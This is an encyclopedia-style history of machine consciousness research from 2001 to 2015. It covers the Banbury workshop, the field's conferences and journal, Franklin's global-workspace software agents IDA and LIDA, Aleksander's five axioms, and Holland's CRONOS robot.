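# The machine consciousness research community, 2001 to 2015

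## How machine consciousness became a research field

Machine consciousness is the attempt to build machines that model consciousness or have it. Researchers also call it artificial consciousness and, now and then, digital sentience. Between 2001 and 2009, a small group of engineers, computer scientists, psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers turned it from a topic of occasional speculation into a field with workshops, special issues and a journal. Ron Chrisley, Rob Clowes and Steve Torrance gave the field two goals in their introduction to the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness*, a 2005 volume from AISB, the British society for artificial intelligence. One was to create artefacts with the mental characteristics that people associate with consciousness, such as awareness, emotion and imagination. The other was to model those characteristics,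 as they occur in nature, in robots and other embodied systems.

The word "consciousness" covers at least two things, which the philosopher Ned Block distinguished in 1995. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as what it is like to see red or feel pain. Access consciousness is the availability of information in a mind for reasoning, report and control of action. A driver who notices a red light normally has both. The light looks a certain way to the driver, who can also use the information that it is red to brake and to explain the stop to a passenger. An engineer can start building access consciousness, since it concerns which parts of a system can use which information, but there is no agreed method for building phenomenal consciousness. The philosopher David Chalmers calls the task of explaining phenomenal consciousness the "hard problem".

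Projects in the field had different aims, and outsiders often could not tell which aim a project was pursuing. In *Progress in machine consciousness* (2008), David Gamez sorted the work into four kinds.

MC1 covers machines with the external behaviour associated with consciousness. People do many things without consciousness. Gamez quotes the neurologist Antonio Damasio on a man who, during an epileptic seizure, drank from a cup of coffee and touched a vase but answered none of the questions put to him. Conversation, though, seems to need consciousness, so MC1 includes the programs that competed for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest modelled on the Turing test. Such a program qualifies however it produces its replies, even if it is an enormous lookup table.

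MC2 covers machines with cognitive characteristics linked to consciousness, such as imagination, emotion or an internal model of the machine's own body. A computer model of fear is MC2 work even if it drives no outward behaviour. The computer doesn't have to feel fear either, just as it can model the price of gold without containing gold, as Gamez points out.

MC3 machines have an architecture that, according to some theory, causes or correlates with human consciousness. For instance, Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and their co-workers simulated networks of neurons to test theories of attention and consciousness. Other MC3 systems were based on global workspace theory, Bernard Baars's proposal that information becomes conscious when it outcompetes other information and is broadcast to many specialised processes at once.

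MC4 is the attempt to make a machine that has experiences. Gamez tentatively cites the "neural animat" of 2001, a system based on living neurons that might conceivably have phenomenal states without the architecture, cognition or behaviour of a conscious human. The physicist Rodney Cotterill instead simulated an infant, CyberChild, and hoped that consciousness might emerge as the simulation developed, without anyone having first worked out what causes it.

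The scheme is most useful for sorting objections. Hubert Dreyfus's claims about what computers cannot do bear mainly on MC1. John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person follows rules for shuffling Chinese characters without understanding them, counts only against MC4. But the categories can overlap. Gamez cites the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's argument that once a robot reproduces most human behaviour, we will have to credit it with experience, because behaviour is our only guide to anyone's experience. On that view, a good enough MC1 machine would also belong in MC4, whatever its builders intended.

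Most machine consciousness researchers did not intend to build a conscious machine. The call for a 2007 symposium, *AI and Consciousness*, distinguished "weak" artificial consciousness, which simulates consciousness or the processes that usually accompany it, from "strong" artificial consciousness, which is actual consciousness. The roboticist Owen Holland had adapted this distinction from Searle. According to the call, most people in the field would describe their work as weak artificial consciousness.

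### The Banbury workshop

Members of the field later treated a meeting called "Can a Machine Be Conscious?" as the field's beginning. It took place on 13–16 May 2001 at the Banbury Center of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, on Long Island. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, Chalmers, the engineer Rodney Goodman, Holland, and Jerry Swartz organised it, and Swartz's foundation paid for it.

The Swartz Foundation's programme, *Can a Machine Be Conscious?* (2001), lists nineteen talks on a wide range of subjects. Chalmers opened with a talk on problems and prospects, and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi offered "recipes for consciousness". Melvyn Goodale spoke about the brain's two visual systems, Luc Steels about language, Susan Blackmore about "meme machines", and Jeff Hawkins, then at the handheld-computer company Handspring, about neuroanatomy. Baars and Dehaene each presented a version of the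 workspace idea. Three of the four research programmes that later defined the field were represented. Igor Aleksander of Imperial College talked about visual consciousness in robots, Holland and Goodman about autonomous robots, and Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis about "conscious" software agents. Franklin said in his title that one such agent was already running and that he didn't know how conscious it was.

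At the end, Koch asked for a show of hands from those who would now answer yes to the question in the title, and all but one person raised a hand. Holland recalled the vote in the *Editorial Introduction* (2003) to a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, and took it to mean that machine consciousness had gone from an interesting philosophical diversion to a real possibility.

The vote is good evidence of the mood in the room. About twenty people with reputations in several sciences were willing to say yes in front of each other, and Holland reports that the result astonished everyone. The vote is poor evidence for much else. Nobody had asked the question at the start, so, as Holland admits, there is no way of knowing whether three days of argument changed anyone's mind. The organisers had also chosen the guests, several of whom were already building systems of the kind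 under discussion, and a scientist who thought the idea confused would have had little reason to come.

In *Can a machine be conscious?*, a paper for the collection that grew out of the workshop, Harnad replied that everything depends on what one means by "machine". For toasters, cars, computers and the robots of the day, Harnad's answer was "almost certainly not". But someone who regards the brain as a kind of machine could raise a hand at Banbury without committing to anything about computers. The central statement of the workshop's final report, which Aleksander quotes in Robohub's *Machine consciousness* (2014), is that the participants knew of no fundamental law or principle that rules out subjective feelings in artefacts. That falls short of knowing how to produce them, but Aleksander credits the meeting with helping to move the conscious machine out of science fiction and into "a sensible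 research program". Koch and Tononi still answered yes, "in theory, anyway", in *Can Machines Be Conscious?* (2008), though Koch would later deny that digital computers could have experiences like ours.

Eric Dietrich, one of the philosophers at the workshop, published a less triumphant account of it the same year, *Banbury Bound, or Can a machine be conscious?* (2001). He counted four philosophers, ten or eleven neuroscientists and psychologists, and six or seven AI researchers, computer scientists and engineers. He reported that each day ended with the same nagging problem: whatever physical process someone had proposed as the basis of consciousness, it was always possible to imagine that process going on in a brain or a computer without any consciousness.

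The candidates for P included language, the integration of complex information, deliberate control of the body, attention, the ability to report internal states, selfhood, and thinking about one's own thoughts. Dietrich divided them into those that are easy to imagine in an unconscious computer, such as language and integration, and those that are as mysterious as the consciousness they are meant to explain, such as selfhood and awareness.

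Demetri Psaltis of Caltech described a program he had written with the graduate student Greg Billock that played a game of capturing desert oases with a herd of camels. To save computation, the program limited its calculations to an "awareness window", a small region of the board. It lacked the information to win if the window was too small, and ran too slowly and missed its turns if the window was too large. The philosopher Andy Clark asked whether the computer was conscious because it used the window. "No, not yet; integration is needed," Psaltis replied. Koch then suggested that the first conscious computer might differ very little from its predecessors, just as the first conscious animal presumably did. Dietrich disagreed, arguing that consciousness is all or nothing, so the first conscious machine will differ from the one before it roughly as people differ from rocks, even if nobody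 notices. Not everyone at Banbury shared this view. The psychologist Axel Cleeremans gave a talk there on consciousness and the self as graded phenomena.

Dietrich thought the problem could exist either because nobody had yet found the right P or because somebody had and we are unable to recognise it. Dietrich favoured the second explanation and blamed a "Cartesian intuition", the feeling that our experience could be the same whatever the physical world were like. Dietrich argued that conscious beings have this intuition because they are conscious, so no physical explanation will ever satisfy them.

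None of this contradicts the vote. Asked whether a computer can be conscious, Dietrich himself answered "You bet." The intuition counts against brains as well as computers, and since brains evidently do support consciousness, it is hardly a reason to think that machines don't. But it does threaten the plan to settle the matter by building something, because if no mechanism ever looks sufficient, a working model of one won't either. In 2018 Riccardo Manzotti and Antonio Chella, two of the field's main organisers, made a related complaint about their own side. They charged the standard approaches, including global workspace and information integration, with an "intermediate level fallacy" because each picks out a mechanism without explaining how it produces experience.

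Researchers at the time worked around the difficulty. After a meeting in Birmingham in 2003, people in the field began to speak of an "engineering" approach. As Chrisley, Clowes and Torrance describe it in the AISB volume, its adherents did not claim to know how to tell whether an artefact was conscious. By their own standard, they would succeed once they had built a system that does the kinds of things that require consciousness when a human does them. In Gamez's terms, this standard applies to MC1 and perhaps MC2, and it does not resolve Dietrich's P.

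### Special issues and borrowed rooms

Holland edited the 2003 special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, the first large collection of papers under the name "machine consciousness". Some of the papers came from the Banbury workshop, and Holland commissioned others afterwards. In the issue, Cotterill described CyberChild, Aaron Sloman and Chrisley wrote about virtual machines, and Aleksander and Barry Dunmall set out five axioms for minimal consciousness.

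Meetings followed quickly. The Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC) held its seventh conference at the University of Memphis from 30 May to 2 June 2003, according to the conference programme, *Models and Mechanisms of Consciousness* (ASSC, 2003). Franklin chaired the programme committee, and on the afternoon of 1 June Sloman, Aleksander and Cleeremans spoke in a plenary symposium on computational models of consciousness. Aleksander's tutorial slides, *Models Consciousness* (2004), also date the conference to 2003, but the lists of meetings in the AISB volume and Gamez wrongly date it to 2002.

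With that date corrected, and with the notices on Conscious Robots (2007), a website that followed the field, the main sequence runs as follows.

| Date | Place | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| May 2001 | Cold Spring Harbor, New York | Swartz Foundation workshop |
| 2001 | Skövde, Sweden | Symposium |
| June 2003 | Memphis, Tennessee | Session at the ASSC's seventh conference |
| 2003 | Birmingham, UK | European Science Foundation workshop |
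| 2003 | Turin, Italy | Workshop of the Exystence research network |
| 2004 | Antwerp, Belgium | Meeting parallel to the ASSC's eighth conference |
| April 2005 | Hertfordshire, UK | One of ten symposia at the AISB convention |
| November 2005 | Agrigento, Sicily | Workshop on artificial consciousness |
| November 2007 | Arlington, Virginia | One of seven AAAI Fall Symposia |
| August 2008 | Helsinki, Finland | Workshop at the Nokia Research Center |

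Gamez also lists meetings on Lesvos in 2006 and in Brazil in 2008. Many of these events were held as part of other conferences. This made them cheap to run and attracted neuroscientists and AI researchers who were already there, but it meant that the field had no regular conference of its own. Dedicated funding was scarce. In 2004, Aleksander listed only two items under "funding": a British research council grant of half a million pounds for Holland's work on robot consciousness, and a European Union call for architectures with awareness of the world and of themselves.

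The Arlington symposium, on 9–11 November 2007, brought machine consciousness to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society in the field. Chella, a roboticist at the University of Palermo, and Manzotti, a psychologist at IULM University in Milan, edited the proceedings. dblp's *AAAI Fall Symposium 2007* lists an introduction, two invited talks and 23 papers. In one talk, Sloman explained why some machines may need qualia, the felt qualities of experience, and how they could have them. In the other, Tononi, with David Balduzzi, proposed measuring consciousness as integrated information, roughly the information in a whole system beyond what its parts carry separately. The papers ranged from a museum-guide robot to the hard problem. Harnad and Peter Scherzer advised their colleagues to first build a robot that could pass a full Turing test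 and worry about feeling afterwards.

The list of authors suggests how small the field was. Nine of the 23 papers had an author who had also presented at the 2005 Hertfordshire symposium or helped to run it, and three more came from Franklin and co-workers, which together made up about half the programme. A participant in the 2008 Helsinki workshop, writing on Conscious Robots, admired the way "a small scientific community" could question its own principles. The Conscious Robots copy of the workshop programme lists familiar names, with Aleksander giving the opening speech, Manzotti chairing the first session and Chella among the speakers.

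Much of the reviewing also happened inside this circle. In 2007 Chrisley, Clowes and Torrance, who had chaired the Hertfordshire symposium, edited a second special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. At about the same time, Chella and Manzotti published a book of fifteen papers, *Artificial Consciousness*. The editors of the special issue asked their contributors to review the book, and the reviews appeared as *Assessing Artificial Consciousness* (Aleksander, Awret and colleagues, 2008). Aleksander and Tom Ziemke, who were among the nine reviewers, had also written chapters of the book. The reviews were still critical. The reviewer of Chella's chapter saw no reason to call the "conscious perception loop" in Chella's robot anything more than a "perception loop", and complained that ordinary engineering was being described in "loaded philosophical terms". Dietrich had made the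 same complaint about the awareness window in 2001, and called the habit "hopeful naming".

The "heterogeneous network of researchers" that Gamez described depended on very few organisers. Holland helped to set up the Banbury meeting and edited the first special issue. Chrisley, Clowes and Torrance were responsible for the Hertfordshire symposium and the second special issue. Chella and Manzotti organised the Agrigento meeting and then produced the book and the AAAI proceedings, and Chella was also responsible for the next venture.

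### A journal, a gap and a second start

In October 2008 a notice on Conscious Robots, *International Journal of Machine Consciousness (IJMC)* (2008), announced a journal to be published by World Scientific, with Chella as editor-in-chief. The journal was meant to give "unity and visibility" to research scattered across many unrelated journals, and each issue would mix provocative theories with testable models. The stated reasons for pursuing machine consciousness were to build machines that resemble human beings, to understand consciousness, and to design more efficient control systems. A fuller version of the aims on Conscious Robots described the field as combining technical disciplines such as robotics with theoretical ones such as philosophy of mind and empirical ones such as neuroscience. Neither version of the aims mentioned ethics.

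The first issue of the International Journal of Machine Consciousness appeared in June 2009, and Conscious Robots reproduced its table of contents. Many of the field's established researchers contributed to its eleven papers. Aleksander's came first, followed by one from John Taylor and one from Baars and Franklin. Chella and Manzotti wrote a "manifesto for robotics", Chrisley wrote on synthetic phenomenology (the description of what experiences, if any, an artificial system has), and Anil Seth defended the weak programme. The issue ended with Chella's review of a book by Aleksander.

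The journal published six volumes from 2009 to 2014 and then stopped, leaving the field without a journal of its own for five years. Neither the encyclopedia entry *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness* nor the philosophy news site Daily Nous, which announced in October 2019 that the journal was "being reborn", gives a reason for the stop.

The journal returned in March 2020 as the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*. World Scientific was still the publisher, and the numbering resumed at volume 7. The new *Aims & Scope* on World Scientific's site lists ethics among the journal's disciplines and refers to robots and AI systems that show "functional consciousness". The first issue, according to its contents page, included a paper on conscious AI without suffering.

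Many of the people were the same. Chella was editor-in-chief again, and he ran a workshop with Manzotti and the philosopher Pietro Perconti at The Science of Consciousness (2020), a large conference series. Steels, who had spoken at Banbury, sat on the World Scientific editorial board, and the 2021 volume in the dblp index has papers by both Franklin and Gamez. Ryota Kanai, of the Japanese company Araya, has since taken over as editor. By March 2024, contributors were also discussing machines they had not built themselves. That month's issue of World Scientific's *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness* (2024) opens with a paper called "Is GPT-4 Conscious?"

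## Franklin's software agents and Aleksander's five axioms

Franklin approached machine consciousness by taking an existing psychological theory and writing software that carries out its steps. Aleksander instead started from his own experience of being conscious and asked what a network of artificial neurons would need to have something like it.

### Global workspace theory

Franklin chose the global workspace theory that Baars set out in books of 1988 and 1997. According to the theory, many small, specialised processes do most of the mind's work unconsciously and rarely communicate with each other. This is enough for routine tasks, so an experienced driver can steer along a familiar road while thinking about dinner. But if a ball rolls into the street, the driver has to combine abilities that usually work separately, such as vision, memories of children chasing balls, and control of the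 brake. No single process has the information to identify which others will be useful.

Baars's solution is to send the message to all of them. Processes with related information form a coalition, and coalitions compete for access to a "global workspace" that holds very little at a time. The winning coalition's message goes to every process, and those that can use it respond. The person is conscious of whatever is in the workspace at that moment. Baars compares this to a theatre where a spotlight falls on one part of the stage while an audience of specialists sits in the dark.

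The theory also explains why consciousness handles so little at once when the brain as a whole handles so much. *LIDA* (Franklin, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2007) points out that simultaneous broadcasts would tend to overwrite one another, so the system has to send them one at a time.

### How IDA finds a sailor a job

Around 2003 the US Navy employed some 280 people, called detailers, to assign new posts to sailors finishing a tour of duty. They had to fill the Navy's jobs, follow about sixty policies, limit moving costs and, as far as possible, give sailors what they wanted. Franklin's group built IDA, the Intelligent Distribution Agent, to do the detailers' work for one community of sailors, the aircraft technicians. Franklin's *An Autonomous Software Agent for Navy Personnel Work* (2003) explains how IDA handles a case.

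The sailor usually writes first, sending an email that gives a name, a social security number and a pay grade, and asks for a new assignment, perhaps in a particular place. Because IDA handles only a few dozen types of message, it can rely on codelets, small pieces of code that each run independently and recognise particular bits of text, instead of parsing the grammar. The codelets write their results to a working memory. Nothing in the working memory is "conscious" yet in Franklin's sense of the word, which he keeps in quotation marks.

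Other codelets, called attention codelets, each monitor the working memory for one kind of situation. When an attention codelet detects its situation, it gathers the codelets carrying the relevant information into a coalition and raises its own activation, a number that helps the coalition compete for broadcast. IDA then broadcasts the winning coalition's contents to all the codelets. Some respond by activating possible actions, such as looking up the sailor's personnel record. IDA picks the action with the highest activation among those whose preconditions hold and whose activation is above a threshold.

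By repeating this process, IDA fetches the sailor's record, searches the Navy's list of vacancies and draws up a shortlist. It then scores each job's fitness for the sailor:

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures how well the job does on one issue or policy, such as moving costs or the rule about sea duty following shore duty, and each w is the weight of that issue. A spreadsheet could do this in one step, but IDA brings each value to "consciousness" with a separate broadcast, and a codelet responds by writing the next value to working memory. This is an inefficient way to add up numbers, and the program needed nearly all the memory of the most powerful desktop machines at the time. But Franklin wanted a model of human thinking as well as a useful program.

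In the next stage, deliberation, IDA starts with the fittest job and constructs a possible timeline in which the sailor leaves the old post on a certain date, takes leave, perhaps attends a training course, travels and arrives. If the sailor would arrive outside the period when the new post is open, IDA records the difference in months as a gap. If the gap is too large, it tries another departure date, and after several failures it may drop the job.

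To choose among the jobs that remain, IDA uses attention codelets with different preferences. One might give most weight to moving costs and propose the second job on the list, even though it leaves a sizeable gap. If no other codelet objects or proposes a different job within a set time, a "timekeeper" codelet marks the job as one to offer. Franklin took this from William James, who argued in 1890 that an idea for an action leads to the action unless an opposing idea comes to mind. To keep two codelets from proposing rival jobs forever, IDA gives a proposal less activation each time it comes up, and the timekeeper shortens the deadline.

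IDA then writes to the sailor with an offer. The sailor may turn it down and ask for another job, or ask to wait for the next list of vacancies. IDA evaluates the request in the same way and replies with its reasons. After perhaps half a dozen messages, the sailor accepts a job or IDA assigns one.

The Navy never used IDA to assign sailors to jobs. Aleksander told a tutorial audience in 2004 that it did, but Franklin's account contradicts him. Two years into the five-year project, the Navy decided that it wanted a different system, with a separate agent for each of more than 300,000 sailors. Franklin's group finished IDA to supply technology for that system and tested it with human detailers playing sailors. Franklin wrote that IDA could do everything a detailer did except write the final orders, but he gave no success rate and didn't compare its choices with the detailers'. The tests support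 the claim that a global workspace can control a program with a complicated job, but they don't show that IDA did the job better than a conventional program would have.

### LIDA and the cognitive cycle

IDA's knowledge was fixed, but its successor LIDA, or Learning IDA, was meant to learn as it ran. Each broadcast could update its knowledge of objects and categories, its memory of events and its repertoire of actions, and artificial emotions would strengthen the learning up to a point. Franklin and colleagues justified learning from broadcasts by arguing that conscious awareness is sufficient for learning. They cited a 1973 study in which people looked at 10,000 pictures for five seconds each, without trying to memorise them, and later recognised them with 96% accuracy. LIDA's design also allows a task, with practice, to run without broadcasts unless something goes wrong.

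Franklin's group described all this as a repeating "cognitive cycle". The agent perceives something, retrieves associated memories, holds a competition for attention, broadcasts the winner, and selects and carries out an action. Harder tasks, such as deliberation, take many cycles, which can overlap as long as the broadcasts occur one at a time. *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* (Madl, Baars and Franklin, 2011) estimated how long a cycle takes in people, mostly from recordings of electrical activity in the brain.

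| Phase | Estimated time in humans |
|---|---|
| Perception | 80–100 ms after the stimulus |
| Start of the conscious broadcast | 200–280 ms after the stimulus |
| Action selection | 60–110 ms after the broadcast starts |
| Whole cycle | 260–390 ms |

They also built two simple agents. One had to press a virtual button when a light turned green, and took about 280 ms on average, while people take about 200. The other simulated an experiment by the psychologist Alan Allport, in which a line jumps through a series of positions on a screen. At low speeds people see the line move, and at high speeds they see flickering lines. The agent stopped registering movement at about the same speed as people do. Allport's results count against the idea that consciousness comes in completely separate moments. LIDA is consistent with them because an important percept can persist from one broadcast to the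 next.

These results are weaker than they look. Madl and colleagues had tuned the agents' parameters to fit human data, so a rough match was expected. The match is also imperfect. After they subtract about 20 ms for the signal to reach the hand, simple reactions in young adults take 170–200 ms, less than the shortest cycle in their model. ACT-R, an older model of the mind built around if-then rules, gives a total of about 235 ms, including the movement. Reaction times therefore can't show whether a global broadcast takes place between stimulus and response.

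LIDA as a whole remained unfinished. Madl and colleagues call the software both "almost completely implemented" and "partially implemented", and they had not yet built the component that selects detailed muscle commands. The publication list of Franklin's group, CCRG's *Papers*, runs to 2023 and includes work on medical diagnosis, animal cognition and moral decisions. That year, *Cognitive modeling, ecological psychology, and musical improvisation* still described LIDA as only partly computational.

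In his abstract for the Banbury workshop, *"Conscious" Software Agents* (2001), Franklin asked whether IDA was "truly conscious in the sense of being sentient" and left the question open. He wrote that IDA had no self, but he thought his group could add one and also make it report its "experiences". He then asked how anyone would support or deny the claim that it was conscious.

By 2011 Franklin was calling LIDA "functionally conscious", meaning that it performs the functions that global workspace theory assigns to consciousness, using broadcasts to guide action and learning. He did not claim that it had phenomenal consciousness. He thought the architecture could support subjective experience if someone knew how to bring it about, and said he might be tempted to attribute experience to a future version that interacted with people in a complex environment.

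### Aleksander's axioms

Aleksander agreed with the engineer Tom Kilburn that there comes a time to stop talking and make something, even if it is a mistake. He thought introspection was a good source of designs, although psychologists distrusted it as evidence. He and Dunmall wrote down five features of their own conscious experience, which they called axioms, and looked for a mechanism that could produce each one.

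| Axiom | What introspection reports | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | I am in the middle of a world "out there" | Neurons that combine sensory signals with signals from the muscles |
| Imagination | I can recall worlds and imagine new ones | Loops of neurons that keep firing, or fire again, without input from the senses |
| Attention | I am conscious only of what I attend to | Circuits that direct the eyes, or the inner image, to what matters |
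| Planning | I imagine future events and choose actions to get what I want | Learned sequences of inner images |
| Emotion | My emotions affect my decisions, and my decisions affect them | Circuits that evaluate perceived and imagined outcomes |

Most of the theory depends on the first mechanism, which Aleksander calls depiction. The fovea, the part of the eye that sees fine detail, covers only a small area, and its image changes whenever the eye moves. Yet the world seems large and stable. Aleksander proposes that the brain uses the signals controlling the eye muscles as an index. Suppose someone looks at a door handle and then at the hinge. Both images fall on the same part of the retina, but the muscle signals differ, so the images activate different neurons further along in the visual system. If each group of neurons stays active for long enough, the patches add up to a picture of the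 door, with the handle and the hinge in the right places. Aleksander cites studies of cells in the brain's visual areas that respond differently depending on where the eyes are pointing.

The idea was also meant to answer Searle. An ordinary program might represent a cat with the symbol C and link it to other symbols for paws and fur. In *Axiomatic Consciousness Theory For Visual Phenomenology In Artificial Intelligence*, Aleksander and Morton (2007) argue that a detailed picture would be better, since a robot could use it to deal with an actual cat. A depiction would also include the movements needed to look at different parts of the cat.

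But the method runs into trouble when the head moves. A neural map big enough to hold everything a person could see by looking around would be wasteful, and it would have no obvious point of view. Aleksander and Morton therefore proposed storing the scene as a set of separate views linked by movements. To learn them, the network uses a rule they call iconic transfer:

(i, s) at time t → i at time t + 1

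Here s is the network's current state (the pattern of activity across its neurons) and i is the input. The network learns to respond to this combination by making the input its next state, thus reproducing what it has just perceived. In the full version, i and s each consist of a view and the movement that goes with it.

Aleksander and Morton tested this on a toy world, a row of letters seen through a three-letter window that could move one letter at a time. Suppose the row is A B C D E, and the window starts at BCD and moves left. The network's state is then (BCD, left), and the next input is (ABC, right), because the window is about to turn back. The network learns to go from the first to the second. When the window returns to BCD and continues right, the network learns (BCD, right) followed by (CDE, left). It now has two memories of BCD, each with a different move attached.

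After training, they started the network in a random state with no view of the row. Such a network responds to an unfamiliar pattern with whatever it learned for the most similar one, picking at random between equally similar patterns. The network soon settled on one of the real three-letter views and began to wander along the row, producing the views and moves it had learned. In our example, BCD might lead to either ABC or CDE. When the network tried an impossible move, such as going left from the leftmost position, it stayed where it was.

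The simulation neatly shows that one simple rule can store both the scenery and the way around it. But it is very small, and the experimenters fed the views straight into the network, so it never tested depiction. Aleksander and Morton proposed extending the method to walking and turning around, which would let a machine imagine what was behind it. They admitted that "except for a toy simulation" the paper was "purely a feasibility study", and they left out planning and emotion. Earlier projects had gone further in some respects. Aleksander's 2004 slides include a mobile robot that looked for a colour of interest and went to get it, which he credited with the first three axioms and half of the fourth. None of the projects he listed covered emotion.

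The rule continued to appear in later work. In *The Informational Mind and the Information Integration Theory of Consciousness*, Gamez (2014) describes Aleksander and Morton's later hypothesis that conscious minds are state structures created by iconic learning. Gamez had also used the axioms to analyse a robot's neural network.

### Experience, or a model of it?

Dietrich criticized the camel game's awareness window as "hopeful naming", a habit he thought was common in AI. He also cited data structures called "knowledge representations", which in his view contain no knowledge for the machine, and the General Problem Solver, a famous early program that was not general.

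One way to apply the complaint is to rename the parts. If we call IDA's conscious broadcast "a message to all codelets", we can still explain everything the program does. This is consistent with Franklin's claim, since he had said that by a "conscious" agent he meant one that implements global workspace theory. The complaint is more serious for Aleksander and Morton, who write about "sensation" and say that their concepts take AI "forward towards phenomenology". Their simulation justifies saying that the network predicts views from moves, but they would need a further argument to show that it senses or imagines anything.

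Whether Franklin's agents were conscious depends on how one reads global workspace theory. If consciousness is the broadcast itself, IDA was conscious while it calculated moving costs. If the broadcast only accompanies experience in human brains, IDA may lack whatever else the brain contributes. Franklin and colleagues wrote that the broadcast is hypothesised to correspond to phenomenal consciousness "in humans", which is compatible with both readings. More tests with detailers wouldn't have settled the question, because IDA would send the same emails either way.

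Aleksander made a similar concession about his own theory, writing in his slides that the five axioms seem to be necessary but that a sufficient set "may be very large and investigator dependent". A machine could therefore satisfy all five and still not be conscious. Thomas Nagel had asked what it is like to be a bat. Aleksander thought his theory could answer a different question, which was what the bat's brain must do for the bat to know what it is like.

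Even the claim that the axioms are necessary is doubtful. They describe the experience of adult humans, who have bodies and plans. IDA's only input is strings of characters, and it has no muscles, so it fails the first axiom however well its broadcasts work. Likewise, Aleksander's letter network has no coalitions and no broadcast, so it doesn't qualify under global workspace theory.

Sloman thought disagreements like this were a sign of a bad question. In *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010), he argued that "consciousness" is too ill-defined to be a scientific goal. Most people say that someone asleep is unconscious, but many also say that a person having a nightmare must be conscious to be frightened. A sleepwalker who opens a door must have seen the handle, and yet is asleep. Sloman complained that AI researchers pick a definition, build something they believe matches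 it and declare success, while everyone with a different definition remains unimpressed. He didn't think Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness helped, since authors use those terms differently too.

He also doubted that introspection could identify what needs explaining, because he thought our view of our own minds might be as primitive as the ancient theory that the world consists of earth, air, fire and water. He saw nothing impossible about a disembodied mathematician, a program that would get excited about a promising proof and anxious about a flaw in it without ever having seen a colour or felt a toothache. If such a program could be conscious, neither a body nor depiction of the kind Aleksander describes is necessary for consciousness.

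Sloman proposed that researchers study the many specific abilities of humans, animals and machines, and the designs that make them possible. Once they had explained all of these, he argued, there would be nothing left to explain. As a test for such a theory, he suggested that a single design should be able to produce robots that study philosophy and come to opposite conclusions, some convinced they have indescribable inner experiences and others that such talk is nonsense. The designers may not add anything just to pass the test. Sloman wrote that no existing design came close, and only parts of his own had been implemented.

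The weak point in the proposal is the claim that nothing would be left. Sloman says that if a machine had every other human mental capacity, it is unclear what one could add that would make any difference. Someone who takes the hard problem seriously will reply that experience could still be missing without affecting what the machine does. Sloman considers this idea of experience incoherent, comparing it to the speed at which the whole universe is moving left. His programme therefore rejects the question about IDA rather than answering it.

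According to Conscious Robots' *Third Issue of the IJMC* (2010), the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* built its June 2010 issue around the paper. Irvine's *How alternative is the alternative?* (2010) agreed that modelling consciousness as a single thing is incoherent, but argued that consciousness research was already moving broadly in the direction Sloman wanted. Aleksander titled his four-page reply "Does Sloman Criticise Sloman?" The title suggests that Sloman's objections also apply to his own work, which seems partly right. Sloman called the notion of consciousness worthless in science, but then cited his work with Chrisley on a machine that could discover something like qualia in itself. Sloman's three papers in the issue take up 113 pages, according to Arrabales's *Free Access to IJMC Sloman Papers*.

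Aleksander later came closer to Sloman's diagnosis. In a 2024 review of *What is it like to be an AI bat?*, he complained that people decide what they think consciousness is and then build an AI to express it, and admitted that "something like this" had driven him when he developed the axioms. He still defended them as an attempt to ask what a system must have before anyone could argue that it was minimally conscious. He hoped that science would eventually be able to judge whether a machine is conscious, so that the answer would not depend only on "the insistence of its creators".

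## Holland's and Chella's robots, and attempts to detect consciousness in them

Holland came to machine consciousness from control engineering. *(Autonomous robots) +(Dynamic environment) +(Intelligent control) =Consciousness?*, his Banbury workshop paper with Goodman, starts from the observation that the animals people suspect of being conscious tend to be the ones they consider intelligent. The most capable controllers that engineers build contain a model of whatever they control, use it to predict where an action would lead, and adapt as conditions change. If intelligent animals work the same way, something in the structure of such controllers may be what allows a system to be conscious.

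This suggested a way to build a conscious robot without first settling what consciousness is. The engineers would start with a simple robot doing a simple job in a simple environment. They would then gradually make the environment harder and give the robot more ability to build and use models so that it could cope. Throughout, they would examine its models for the functions and typical malfunctions of consciousness. Holland and Goodman expected the key step to come when the robot's world model split into two linked models, one of the world and one of the robot. They speculated that the self-model would "turn out to be a conscious entity".

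Separating the robot's model of itself from its model of the world makes sense as engineering. A robot that moves from a kitchen to a garden needs a new model of its surroundings, but its body hasn't changed, so it saves work by keeping one model of its body and placing it in each new scene. It is much less clear why the self-model should be conscious. Holland drew on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who opposed building conscious machines on ethical grounds but had a theory that seemed to explain how one might work. In Metzinger's view, the self is a model the brain constructs. The model is "transparent", meaning that the brain doesn't represent it as a model, so people take themselves to be what it depicts.

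Holland and Goodman tried out the early steps on a simple robot. *A Cognitive Robot Architecture Based on 3D Simulator* describes it as a Khepera, a miniature wheeled robot, with a neural network that let it simulate its own actions. The published version of the theory, *Robots with internal models* (2003), states, "we would like to build a conscious machine". Holland's later claims were more cautious. His 2007 paper, *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness*, suggests that the self-model might offer "a useful analogue of a conscious entity".

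### CRONOS and its simulated double

By then Holland had the money for a much larger robot. According to Innovations Report's *Ground-breaking research to develop ‘conscious’ robot*, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council gave the project £493,290 from its Adventure Fund for risky research, choosing it as one of 13 from almost 700 applications. Holland led the work at the University of Essex, and Tom Troscianko, an expert on primate vision, led a team at Bristol working on the robot's visual system. They called the robot CRONOS, short for "Conscious Robot (Or Near Offer) System" according to ECCEROBOT, a successor project.

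A robot with a self-model needs a body to model, and Holland and Knight (2006), in *The Anthropomimetic Principle*, reasoned that this body should be like a human one, since human consciousness is the only kind we have reliable information about. Most humanoid robots were human only in outline, with stiff motors built into their joints, but Holland and Rob Knight wanted to copy the inside as well. They moulded life-size bones by hand from a plastic that softens in hot water. For muscles they used electric screwdriver motors, which wound up kite line attached to elastic cord. If someone pushed the finished robot's arm down, the elbow flexed, the shoulder moved, and the spine bent and twisted.

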